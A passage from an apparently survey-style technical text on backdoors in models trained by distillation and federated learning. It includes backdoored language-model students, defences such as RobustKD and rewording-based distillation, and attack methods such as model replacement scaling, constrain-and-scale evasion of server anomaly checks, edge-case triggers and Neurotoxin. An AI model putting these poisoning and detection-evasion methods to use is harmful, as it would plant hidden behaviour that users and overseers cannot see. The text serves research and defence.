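$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(T((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,c\big)\right]+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$
The first term is small when the teacher assigns the altered images to $c$, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image.
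2. The developer repeats the search for every class.
3. The developer finds the median mask size and the median distance of the sizes from it, and multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation.
4. The developer flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median by more than two of these units.

Suppose the median mask covers 80 pixels, the median distance from that value is 10 pixels, and one class's mask covers only 15. Multiplying the median distance by the standard factor of 1.4826 gives a unit of 14.8 pixels. The class is 65 pixels, or 4.4 units, below the median, so its mask and pattern probably resemble a real trigger. The developer can then train the teacher to classify images correctly even when they contain that pattern.

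The search can find only patterns that change the teacher's predictions. SCAR trains the teacher to classify triggered images correctly, so the real trigger gives a high loss in the first step and the search moves away from it. The developer could instead search the finished student, where the trigger works. But SCAR and BackWeak spread their triggers over the whole image, so the masks found by the search might not be unusually small.

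Scanning the teacher also doesn't protect the student if the attacker has poisoned only the distillation data. The attack in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* uses a clean teacher, so a scan would correctly find nothing, but the student still gets a backdoor.

Other detectors, such as SCALE-UP, examine inputs. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by increasingly large factors and records the model's confidence. With most backdoors, confidence stays high on triggered images and falls on clean ones. When Wang and Zhao tried it on three BackWeak teachers, confidence fell in much the same way on triggered and clean images. Even when SCALE-UP works, it needs a triggered image, so it is more useful for screening a deployed model's inputs than for approving a teacher.

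### RobustKD

In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented RobustKD, a method meant to remove the backdoor during feature distillation. They found that features, the values in a model's inner layers, typically had at least 30% more variance in backdoored models than in clean ones. They suggest this is because a backdoored model concentrates on the part of the image that contains the trigger. This explanation fits triggered images better than clean ones, and the developer has only clean images.

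RobustKD works as follows.

1. The developer passes clean images through the teacher and averages the features $F$ at each layer. The averages are the starting values of a correction $p$.
2. The developer adds the correction with strength $m$, giving new features $F'=F+m\,p$.
3. The developer adjusts the correction to minimise $\mathrm{Var}(F')-\sum_i y_i\log B(F')$, where $B$ is the teacher's last layer and $y$ the true label. The first term reduces the variance, and the second keeps the teacher's answers to clean images correct.
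4. The student learns to match $F'$ instead of $F$.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested RobustKD on four image datasets against two attacks designed to survive reuse of a model. The students' attack success rates were 49% to 96% after ordinary feature distillation and 0.7% to 10.5% with RobustKD. Students trained with RobustKD lost 0.7 to 6.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, averaging 2.5. The defence was somewhat weaker when the student's design closely resembled the teacher's, with attack success rates of up to 13.3%.

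These results may be better than a real developer would get. RobustKD's published algorithm measures the attack success rate in every round to set the correction's strength and decide when to stop, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate. The method may still work without it, because RobustKD removed at least 70% of the backdoor at every strength the researchers tried. They did not test it on ADBA, SCAR or BackWeak.

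### Comparing each prompt with a rewording

Fu and colleagues call their defence for on-policy distillation Difference Gated Distillation. It has six steps.

1. The developer ignores common words in a prompt and treats the uncommon ones as possible triggers.
2. A language model helps to replace these with synonyms and checks that the task and meaning stay the same.
3. The student writes its response to the original prompt.
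4. At each position $k$ in the response, the teacher computes probabilities $q_k$ for the original prompt and $q_k^R$ for the reworded one.
5. The developer measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,
$$s_k=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q_k\|M_k)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q_k^R\|M_k),\qquad M_k=\tfrac12(q_k+q_k^R).$$
6. If $s_k$ exceeds a threshold, the student learns from $q_k^R$. Otherwise it learns from $q_k$.

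In the earlier example, the teacher began 90% of its answers with "Sure" when the trigger was present and 1% when it was absent. The divergence is about 0.5, 200 times the recommended threshold of 0.0025. But a harmless shift from 50% to 58% also exceeds the threshold, so the defence must often discard normal teaching too.

With 2% of prompts triggered, the defence reduced the student's attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0% and its false trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%. The best alternative was ONION, which deletes words that look out of place in a prompt, with an attack success rate of 30.8%. Three methods that alter or retrain the model's weights left rates of 41% to 55%. All four alternatives had false trigger rates above 20%, so their students answered more harmful requests without the trigger than the undefended student did.

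The table shows the effect of the threshold, in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Threshold | Attack success | False triggers | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 24.3 |
| 0.0025 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 35.2 |
| 0.005 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 73.1 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
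| 0.01 | 31.7 | 5.8 | 75.0 | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| 0.02 | 40.0 | 9.2 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 35.4 |

Students trained with the recommended threshold score 6.8 points lower on IFEval and 4.4 points lower on MMLU than those trained with the loosest one. The total drop caused by the defence is unknown because Fu and colleagues give no scores for a student trained without it. The GSM8K scores vary too much between runs to compare.

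The test also suited the defence unusually well, because the researchers had chosen uncommon trigger words and placed them where a synonym would not change the answer. The defence finds and replaces this kind of trigger. T-MTB would probably escape it, because its trigger words are common and the developer would ignore them. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as a request about a certain subject, could also survive the rewording.

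### Text or probabilities?

Sequence distillation is an easy precaution if the trigger is absent from the distillation data, but it does not guarantee a clean student. Dubiński and colleagues transferred a weak backdoor through text alone after millions of training examples.

Training the student only on the teacher's text helps much less if the data do contain the trigger. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, sequence distillation transferred the backdoor almost as well as standard logit distillation. Sumit and colleagues found a larger difference in Qwen students with an appended trigger, where selectivity was 0.40 with text alone and 0.51 with both text and probabilities. Students without a teacher had a selectivity of 0.01, so text alone produced about three quarters of the increase that text and probabilities produced together.

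Text also has the advantage that the developer can read it. In sequence distillation, a student learns to give harmful answers to triggered prompts because its training data contains such answers, so deleting them should remove most of the backdoor. Deleting harmful answers failed in on-policy distillation, where the teacher's probabilities carried the backdoor even when every response was harmless. Filtering is also less useful if the target behaviour looks innocent, such as a refusal or a preference for one company's products.

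### Distillation as a cleaning method

Before researchers worried much about backdoors surviving distillation, some used distillation to remove them. In 2020, Yoshida and Fujino proposed distilling a backdoored classifier into a new one on clean, unlabelled images. The developer could then run both models on the original training data and discard the examples on which they disagreed, since these were probably poisoned. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) also distilled a suspect teacher without labels, but its student started from a partly reset copy of the teacher's weights. The images did not have to belong to the classes the teacher had learned.

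*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) uses distillation to repair a network without making it smaller. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean images, which weakens the backdoor. This copy becomes the teacher and the original network becomes the student. At several layers, the developer adds up the strength of the activations at each position in the image to produce an attention map. The student then learns to match the teacher's maps while still classifying the clean images correctly.

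The method works because clean images are less likely to activate the backdoor's neurons in the fine-tuned copy, so the student learns to rely less on those neurons. When the researchers swapped the roles, using the original network to teach the fine-tuned copy, attack success fell only slightly. A teacher trained from scratch on clean images reduced the average attack success rate by more than 80%, but a poor teacher can also teach the student flawed features. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) compared several teachers for repairing encoders, networks that turn images into features for other models to use. A fine-tuned teacher was again the best, though only by 0.02 on a score that combined accuracy and attack success.

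Wang and Zhao applied Neural Attention Distillation to BackWeak teachers and then distilled students from the repaired teachers. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, before and after the repair. The last column shows how often BackWeak's trigger produced the target class in a student of a clean teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's attack success | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's attack success | Student's clean accuracy | Trigger on a clean student |
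|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 100.0 → 5.8 | 88.0 → 70.7 | 97.5 → 3.3 | 89.8 → 85.7 | 3.7 |
| VGG-16 | 99.9 → 5.8 | 86.1 → 77.1 | 99.3 → 3.2 | 88.9 → 86.3 | 3.4 |
| RegNet-Y | 99.9 → 11.1 | 87.3 → 63.0 | 96.6 → 9.8 | 89.3 → 83.9 | 11.9 |

The repair removed the backdoor completely, since the trigger worked no better on these students than on clean ones. The repair badly damaged the teachers, but the students lost only 2.6 to 5.4 points of accuracy, probably because they also trained on true labels. Wang and Zhao think BackWeak depends on small shifts in the teacher's outputs, which fine-tuning easily erases. They suggest ADBA and SCAR might resist this kind of repair better, but only because their triggers fool clean networks too.

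Plain distillation on clean images still removes most ordinary backdoors, but INK and BackWeak were designed to survive it. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) extends INK's approach by automatically searching clean images for existing patterns, including spatial-frequency patterns, to use as triggers. BackWeak's plain white patch survived distillation in most tests, so the paper's claim that distillation on clean data inevitably erases artificial triggers is too strong.

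### Auditing a distilled language model

Repairing a model reduces its accuracy, so a developer may first want to know whether the student has a backdoor and where it came from. Sumit and colleagues recommend an audit that tests teacher and student on the same inputs.

1. The developer takes prompts that neither model saw in training and makes several versions of each: one unchanged, one with the suspected trigger, and several with control strings of the same length.
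2. The developer puts the trigger and controls in more than one position.
3. Both models answer every version several times, and the developer counts the answers that show the target behaviour.
4. The developer calculates each model's selectivity and compares the models prompt by prompt.
5. The developer trains another student on the same data without the teacher and tests it in the same way.

Sumit and colleagues counted only exact matches of the target sentence, so a developer should look for paraphrases too. Testing the trigger in several positions matters because a student may respond to it only in the positions where it appeared in the training data, as the Gemma students did.

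The controls should also vary in meaning. In one experiment, the trigger was "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Qwen students refused 96% of prompts containing it, but they also refused 56% of prompts with control sentences, compared with 45% for their teachers. Requests for a clear explanation or a concise answer often made the students refuse, though they rarely had that effect on the teachers. A developer who used only controls about weather or meeting rooms would have missed this change.

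If the student trained without a teacher also responds to the trigger, the dataset contains complete poisoned examples, and a more trustworthy teacher won't help. This comparison is useful only if the dataset came with answers. If it contained only prompts and the developer paid people to answer them, the student trained without a teacher would be clean whether or not the prompts contained a trigger.

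The audit takes fairly little compute for small models, since Sumit and colleagues needed only 7,680 short answers per model. But students distilled from the same teacher differed noticeably when the researchers changed the training order and which prompts contained the trigger, so a developer who retrains the student should repeat the audit.

The audit's main weakness is that the developer must already suspect a particular trigger. Obvious candidates are uncommon strings that recur in the distillation data and words that sharply change the teacher's probabilities when replaced. Neither search is likely to find a trigger that combines common words.

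### Attackers who know about the defence

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested RobustKD against an attacker who had adapted to it by adding a term to one of their attacks that kept the teacher's feature variance low. On CIFAR-100, students' attack success rates rose from 3.3–13.3% to 12.9–19.4%. With 100 classes, a clean student would give the target answer only about 1% of the time, so a substantial backdoor remained. An attacker could go further by running RobustKD while training the teacher and selecting whatever backdoor survived.

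Other researchers have tested scanning and plain distillation by designing attacks to defeat them. SCAR is in effect an adaptive attack on scans of the teacher, and INK and BackWeak are adaptive attacks on cleaning by distillation. All three attacks succeeded in their developers' tests.

Fu and colleagues did not test their defence against an attacker who knew about it. BackWeak's failure against Neural Attention Distillation is also weak evidence about such an attacker, because Wang and Zhao did not modify BackWeak to resist the repair. They expect making that change to be difficult for an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's data or training settings.

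## How one client's update changes the shared model

In the simplest attack on federated learning, a malicious client adds poisoned examples to its own data, trains as instructed and returns the resulting update. The client could also write the update directly, but this attack doesn't require it.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this simple attack on ten clients training a shared classifier of clothing photographs. To make the global model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker, one client added 1,000 copies of the picture, labelled "sneaker", to its share of about 6,000 images. The attack failed completely, although around 50 poisoned examples can be enough in ordinary central training.

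The attack fails because averaging shrinks the malicious client's change to a tenth of its size, and honest clients then tend to undo what remains by training on correct labels. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who only poisons data needs the server to select it often, and that even then the backdoor develops very slowly.

### Scaling the update

A client can overcome dilution by multiplying its update before sending it. To find the right factor, let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker wants as the next global model, and $L_a$ the model that the attacker returns. Let $w$ be the share of the attacker's update that the server adds to the global model $G^t$, and $H$ the total that the honest clients add after averaging. The averaging formula becomes

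$$G^{t+1} = G^t + w\,(L_a - G^t) + H.$$

Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ and solving for $L_a$ gives

$$L_a = G^t + \frac{X-G^t-H}{w} \approx G^t + \frac{1}{w}\,(X-G^t).$$

The attacker therefore trains $X$, subtracts the current global model and multiplies the difference by $\gamma = 1/w$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The approximation ignores $H$, which the attacker doesn't know, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that $H$ becomes small as training converges, because the honest updates then mostly reflect quirks in each client's data and cancel out.

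For example, suppose one of the model's parameters is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.80. Ten clients have equal weight, so $w$ is 0.1, and the nine honest updates to this parameter sum to 0.02.

| Attack | Attacker's update | Sum of all ten updates | New global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.532 |
| Scaled by ten | 3.00 | 3.02 | 0.802 |
| Scaled by ten, with every update clipped to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.512 |

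Without scaling, the parameter moves about a tenth of the way to the attacker's value. With scaling, the honest updates push it slightly past that value. In the last row, the server shrinks any update above a size limit, which removes nearly all of the attacker's influence. The honest updates are already below the limit. A real attacker applies the same factor to millions of parameters at once.

The scaling factor depends on the server's settings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used $w=\eta/K$, where $K$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is the global learning rate. In their image experiment, $K$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so the attacker had to scale its update by 100 even though only ten clients took part in each round. The word-prediction experiment had about 80,000 clients and a global learning rate of 800, which also gives a factor of 100.

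*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the scaling factor as $\gamma = \sum_i n_i/(\eta\,n_a)$ for a server that weights clients by their amount of data. Here $n_a$ is the attacker's number of examples, and the sum covers all clients in the round. With $\eta=1$, a client with 1% of the round's data must scale its update by 100. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that the attacker could instead claim to have more data than it does.

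The attacker doesn't need to know the exact factor. In the word-prediction experiment, factors below 100 still gave high attack success rates, and larger ones did not ruin the model's general accuracy. An attacker who knows neither $K$ nor $\eta$ can start with a small factor, increase it each round and test the backdoor on the next global model.

A greater difficulty is that $H$ may not be small. Suppose that, early in training, each of the nine honest clients in the example submits an update of +0.10 for the parameter. Their updates then sum to 0.90, and the scaled attack produces 0.89 instead of 0.80. Wu and colleagues found that honest updates did not cancel out in their experiments, so they chose a factor between 1 and the number of clients by trial. They needed higher factors when the clients' data were more alike.

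Bhagoji and colleagues state that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that it works in any round, but honest clients soon overwrite a backdoor inserted very early. In practice, both views imply that an attacker should wait until later in training.

### Semantic backdoors in images and text

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on image classification and word prediction. For images, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, and the server picked ten in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were painted green, had a racing stripe or stood in front of a wall with vertical stripes. For text, the researchers trained a next-word predictor on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as a client and picking 100 per round. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence, such as "pasta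 from Astoria is", and the attacker chose the next word the model would suggest, such as "delicious".

With semantic triggers like these, the attacker does not need to be present when the backdoor activates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every car that uses the backdoored model makes this mistake when it passes the unaltered advertisement, whereas an attacker without a backdoor would have to alter hundreds of billboards to fool the cars' cameras.

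To train $X$ on images, the attacker included 20 examples with the trigger in each batch of 64 and labelled the rest correctly. For text, the attacker replaced the ends of ordinary passages with the trigger sentence and computed the loss only on its last word, so training was less likely to change the model's other predictions. In both tasks, the attacker trained for longer than honest clients but at a lower learning rate, which kept $X$ close to the current global model.

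In the single-round experiments, the server picked one malicious client once. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Poisoned data without scaling had failed to introduce the backdoor. One update could carry ten different trigger sentences. Each then worked at least 90% of the time, and general accuracy fell by less than 1%.

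The image dataset contained only 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 with striped walls. For each feature, the researchers held out three images and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. This is weak evidence that the model would misclassify any green car. The researchers also gave the attacker all the training images with these features, so no honest client had examples that contradicted the backdoor.

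Model replacement also worked when the trigger was an artificial pattern of pixels, but the attacker then needed 20,000 ordinary images, compared with 640 for the semantic triggers. With fewer, the model classified most images as birds, whether or not they had the pattern. A typical client is unlikely to have 20,000 labelled images.

In another set of experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of clients and attacked whenever the server picked any of them. If the server picked several at once, they divided the update so that the parts added up to a single replacement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds. For images, model replacement using 1% of clients was as effective as poisoned data alone using 20%.

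The 50% success rate that eight compromised clients achieved is high for word prediction, since such a model correctly predicts the next word of ordinary text only about 20% of the time. The paper's introduction compares these eight with 400 clients who only poison their data, but its results put the second number at 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000. Scaling therefore reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of either 50 or 250.

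### Making the update look normal

A scaled update can be 100 times as large as the change the attacker actually wants, so a server that sees individual updates might reject it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed a method called constrain-and-scale for this situation. The attacker trains $X$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}.$$

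The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$, measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$, measures how abnormal the model would look to the server. The coefficient $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The method has four steps.

1. The attacker starts from the current global model and mixes backdoor examples into its ordinary training data.
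2. It trains on the combined loss and lowers the learning rate as training proceeds.
3. It stops once the loss on the backdoor examples is small enough.
4. It multiplies the difference between the result and the global model by $\gamma$ and sends it to the server.

The abnormality term can be any quantity the server might check, but the attacker must know or guess which one. For example, if the server measures the angle between each returned model and the previous global model, the attacker can use one minus the cosine of that angle, which is zero when the two models point in the same direction. Against this check, constrain-and-scale achieved higher attack success than training without the term and then using a smaller scaling factor. Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so the attacker can leave the term out.

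Bhagoji and colleagues approached the same problem by separating the backdoor from the main task. Their attack changes the global model in a similar way, but it has no trigger because it aims to change the answer for only one chosen picture. In the basic version, the malicious client trained only on a picture of a sandal mislabelled as a sneaker and multiplied its update by ten. By the fourth round, the global model gave "sneaker" a probability of 99% for that picture, and it still learned to classify other pictures well. The same method worked on a model that predicts income from US census data.

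However, the malicious client's model was much less accurate than the global model, so a server that tested each returned model could have rejected it. Bhagoji and colleagues first added terms to the loss that rewarded accuracy on correctly labelled data and similarity to honest updates. This version passed an accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. They then had the attacker alternate between training for the attack and training to avoid detection.

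1. The attacker trains briefly on the mislabelled picture.
2. It multiplies the resulting change by ten.
3. Starting from there, it trains for ten steps on correctly labelled data, with a penalty for differing from the honest clients' average update in the previous round.
4. It repeats this cycle several times and sends the result without further scaling.

The extra training on correct labels restores most of the ordinary accuracy lost to the scaled change. The returned models were about as accurate as the global model, and their distances from the honest updates were in the normal range. However, the attack took effect more slowly. The global model gave "sneaker" a probability of 17% in the second round and 88% in the fourth, compared with 63% and 99% for the basic version.

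This method scales only the part of the update that serves the attack, whereas model replacement scales all of it. The difference matters most early in training, when every client's update includes a large step towards better general accuracy. If all ten clients would take the same step, model replacement adds the attacker's full step to nine tenths of a step from the honest clients, so the global model moves almost twice as far as it should. This probably explains why Bhagoji and colleagues found that scaling an update from poisoned data harmed the global model, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who attacked later in training, did not see this harm.

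Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the alternative attack works only if the malicious client takes part in every round, because the model otherwise loses the change. They also report that the attack affects only a single picture and does not converge for large networks.

### What the attacker doesn't control

The attacker controls its own clients' data, training and updates, but not which clients the server picks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a patient attacker still gets many chances, because operators often keep training a model after they deploy it. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, attackers who appeared at regular intervals did only slightly better than attackers whom the server picked at random.

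The attacker also can't see what honest clients send in the current round, but it can estimate their contribution. If the server picks the attacker in successive rounds, the attacker can compare the global models it receives, subtract the effect of its own update and assume that the honest clients will send similar updates again. Bhagoji and colleagues tried two ways of using this estimate. In one, the attacker began its training from the predicted global model, and the probability of "sneaker" in the second round rose from 63% to 82% with the basic attack and from 17% to 47% with the alternating one.

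When the attacker instead subtracted the estimate from its finished update, as the exact formula for $L_a$ suggests, the attack became less successful and the global model learned less well. Subtracting a perfect estimate would cancel all the honest clients' progress in that round, which may explain the damage to the model.

Honest clients may also have correctly labelled examples of the inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Sun and colleagues allowed for this in a test with handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones, while honest clients could have correctly labelled sevens by the same writers. The attack became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model of fixed size has trouble learning so many exceptions, and that honest clients can correct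 them.

The attacker doesn't decide when training ends. If the operator releases the model immediately after a successful attack, users receive the backdoor at full strength, but every further honest round may weaken it. Many researchers therefore assume that the attacker attacks repeatedly. In *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022), for example, the attacker repeats model replacement until training ends.

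### Is single-round replacement realistic?

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take model replacement, an attack that needs only one round. *BaFFLe* (2020), which proposes detecting backdoors using client feedback, calls it potentially devastating and uses it as the benchmark for its defence. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, consider it less realistic than sending backdoored updates over many rounds. They argue that replacing the model undetected usually requires privileged access and precise control over how the server combines updates.

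The attacker needs less than this argument implies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled a client's software but not the server, and their attack worked with an inexact scaling factor. The alternative that Wehbi and colleagues prefer is also demanding, since up to 30% of the participating clients in their experiments were malicious.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks that lower a model's general accuracy instead of adding a backdoor. Its main criticism concerns the number of attackers. Some earlier work assumed that an attacker could control 25% of clients, which for Google's Gboard keyboard would mean about 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only two kinds of poisoning practical, and one of them is a form of attack in which clients manipulate their weights. But they thought such attacks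 unlikely to be a major risk among organisations such as banks and hospitals, which sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software.

There are better reasons to doubt that a single update would compromise a real system. The attack works only if the server picks the attacker late enough in training for honest updates to cancel out, and if honest clients have little data that contradicts the backdoor. Most importantly, the server must accept an update of almost any size. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that deployed applications used plain averaging, which has no size limit, but an operator can easily add one. In the worked example, a limit of 0.10 reduced the attacker's contribution from 0.30 to 0.01, so the attacker would need about 30 such updates to move the parameter as far, even if honest updates never moved it back.

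## Backdoors that last and stay within update limits

Because update-size limits and honest clients' training make single-round model replacement unreliable, researchers have looked for backdoors that fade slowly under that training and that an attacker can build up from small updates.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Honest clients usually have no examples with the trigger, so their training doesn't correct the backdoor directly. The backdoor fades because it shares weights with the main task. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this using the example of a single weight that an attacker has raised. If the main task uses that weight, a later honest update may lower it, and the chance that the attacker's change survives falls with every round. If honest clients hardly use the weight, it can keep the value the attacker gave it.

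In the earlier worked example, the attacker wanted to raise a parameter from 0.50 to 0.80. Suppose the attacker succeeds, and every honest round then removes a fixed fraction $r$ of the remaining change. After $n$ rounds, $0.30\,(1-r)^n$ is left. Half the change disappears after about 14 rounds if $r$ is 5%, and after about 69 rounds if $r$ is 1%.

Dai and Li (2023) investigated in *Chameleon* which of the honest clients' data erase a backdoor. In round 3,000, they replaced a CIFAR-10 model with one that classified cars in front of striped walls as birds. They then removed one class of images at a time from the data that honest clients trained on afterwards. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other car images and faded sooner when they removed the birds. Removing any other class made very little difference.

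The network computes similar features for a car in front of a striped wall and for any other car, so training it to recognise ordinary cars also pushes the triggered images back towards the label "car". Dai and Li call these ordinary cars interferers. They call images of birds, the target class, facilitators because honest training on them helps the model retain the backdoor.

### Building a backdoor from small updates

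A server that limits update size usually clips each update $u$, replacing it with $u\cdot\min(1,\rho/\|u\|)$, where $\rho$ is the largest size it allows. With $m$ equally weighted clients in a round, one attacker can then move the global model by at most $\rho/m$. If the attacker takes part in every round and honest clients remove a fraction $r$ of the accumulated change each time, the change after $n$ rounds is at most

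$$d_n=\frac{\rho}{m}\cdot\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}\le\frac{\rho}{m\,r}.$$

In the worked example, clipping left the attacker 0.01 per round. Moving the parameter by 0.30 takes 30 rounds without fading and 36 rounds if $r$ is 1%. If $r$ is 5%, the change levels off at 0.20, so the attacker never reaches 0.30. Real weights don't all fade at one rate, but the example shows why a longer-lasting backdoor is also easier to plant under a size limit.

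Zhang and colleagues clipped updates at the smallest size that did not slow ordinary training. In each attacked round, one of the ten clients was malicious. An ordinary attack needed 40 such rounds before all of its triggers worked every time.

A backdoor can work well while the attacker keeps sending updates but disappear quickly once those updates stop. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, therefore define persistence as the attack success that remains after a stated number of rounds with only honest updates, reported with clean accuracy in the same round. They treat success during poisoning as a measure of exposure. Of the 19 studies of coordinated attackers they reviewed, 12 gave no results for a period with only honest updates. In one of the others, the attack retained 99.5% success on handwritten digits after 120 honest rounds, but 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs, so persistence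 on one task is a poor guide to persistence on another.

Zhang and colleagues measure persistence as a lifespan, the number of rounds the attack success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. Dai and Li use a similar measure with an adjustable threshold. Lifespans are easy to compare across attacks, but they don't distinguish a backdoor whose success rate falls to 45% from one whose rate falls to zero.

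### Triggers from rare inputs

An attacker can choose triggers that honest clients rarely have in their data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) call backdoors with such triggers edge-case backdoors. If $P(x)$ is the probability of an input $x$, the attacker uses inputs with $P(x)\le p$ for some small $p$ above zero. The paper excludes inputs with zero probability because a defender can detect those more easily.

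For CIFAR-10, they collected 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in the dataset, and labelled them "truck". For handwritten digits, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labelled them "1". For text, they labelled positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The model would normally have handled each of these inputs correctly.

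Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the attack, which need increasing access.

1. The attacker controls only its data. It mixes edge-case examples with ordinary ones and trains as instructed.
2. The attacker also controls the training procedure. Every few steps, it moves its model $w_a$ back to within a distance $\delta$ of the current global model $w$:
$$w_a\leftarrow w+\min\left(1,\frac{\delta}{\|w_a-w\|}\right)(w_a-w).$$
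3. The attacker combines this projection with model replacement. It trains within a smaller distance so that the scaled update still fits the limit, and it needs to know how much data all the chosen clients have.

Projection during training keeps the attacker's update inside the permitted region, so the attacker can look for the best backdoor available there. If the server instead clips a finished update, the result may be too weak to contain a working backdoor. Constrain-and-scale adds a penalty to the loss for a purpose similar to projection's.

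With one malicious update every ten rounds, the two versions of the attack that use projection could get past every defence that Wang and colleagues tried, if carefully tuned. The version in which the attacker controls only its own data succeeded more slowly against clipping, and on CIFAR-10 it failed against two filters that reject unusual updates. The attacker kept sending malicious updates during these tests, so the high success rates show that the models were vulnerable, but not whether the backdoors would last after the attacks stopped.

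To test whether rarity matters, Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled edge-case examples. The attack weakened as the honest share rose to 50% and then 90%, but was still fairly strong at 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary attack lasted longer with phrases about roads in particular places than with more common phrases. Both results fit the explanation that honest clients erase a backdoor faster when they have data resembling its trigger.

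This advantage comes with a narrower effect, because the model makes the error only on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that such errors can still do serious harm because they may mainly affect small groups of users, such as people with uncommon handwriting.

### Weights that honest clients seldom change

The Neurotoxin attack uses common triggers but plants the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change much. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the size of an honest update, so the attacker can avoid those weights and still have nearly the whole model to work with.

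1. The attacker obtains the combined update from the previous round, for example by subtracting one global model from the next.
2. It finds the $k$% of weights that changed most.
3. It trains on poisoned data, setting the gradient to zero for those weights at every step.
4. It keeps the update within the server's limit and sends it.

The attacker must control its own training but doesn't need to see any individual honest update, so secure aggregation doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker does need a recent combined update, which may be hard to obtain on a phone that the server rarely picks.

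Zhang and colleagues found that excluding a small share of the weights (a low $k$) made the backdoor last longer, but excluding too large a share made the backdoor harder to learn. Across the ten tasks they tested, Neurotoxin backdoors usually lasted two to five times as long as backdoors from the same attack without the exclusion.

The table gives the lifespans, in rounds, of backdoors in a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. The full trigger was a three-word phrase about people of a certain skin colour, which the model completed with an insult. With the shorter triggers, the model also had to predict the rest of the phrase.

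| Malicious rounds | Clients per round | Trigger | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | Three words | 17 | 70 |
| 40 | 10 | Three words, with noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |
| 80 | 10 | Three words | 78 | 123 |
| 80 | 10 | Two words | 54 | 93 |
| 80 | 10 | One word | 32 | 122 |
| 150 | 100 | Three words | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted longer than the ordinary attack's in every row, but the advantage depends on how many rounds the attacker can poison. With the three-word trigger, they lasted about four times as long after 40 malicious rounds and 1.6 times as long after 80. The ordinary attack gained more from the extra rounds, although other settings may also have differed between these experiments.

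Server noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan by a larger proportion than the ordinary backdoor's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because honest updates already disturb the weights that hold the ordinary backdoor, whereas noise is a new disturbance to the weights that Neurotoxin uses.

They also measured how sensitive each backdoor is to changes in the weights. Near a minimum of the backdoor loss $L$, a small change $v$ in the weights $\theta$ has the effect

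$$L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12 v^{\top}Hv,$$

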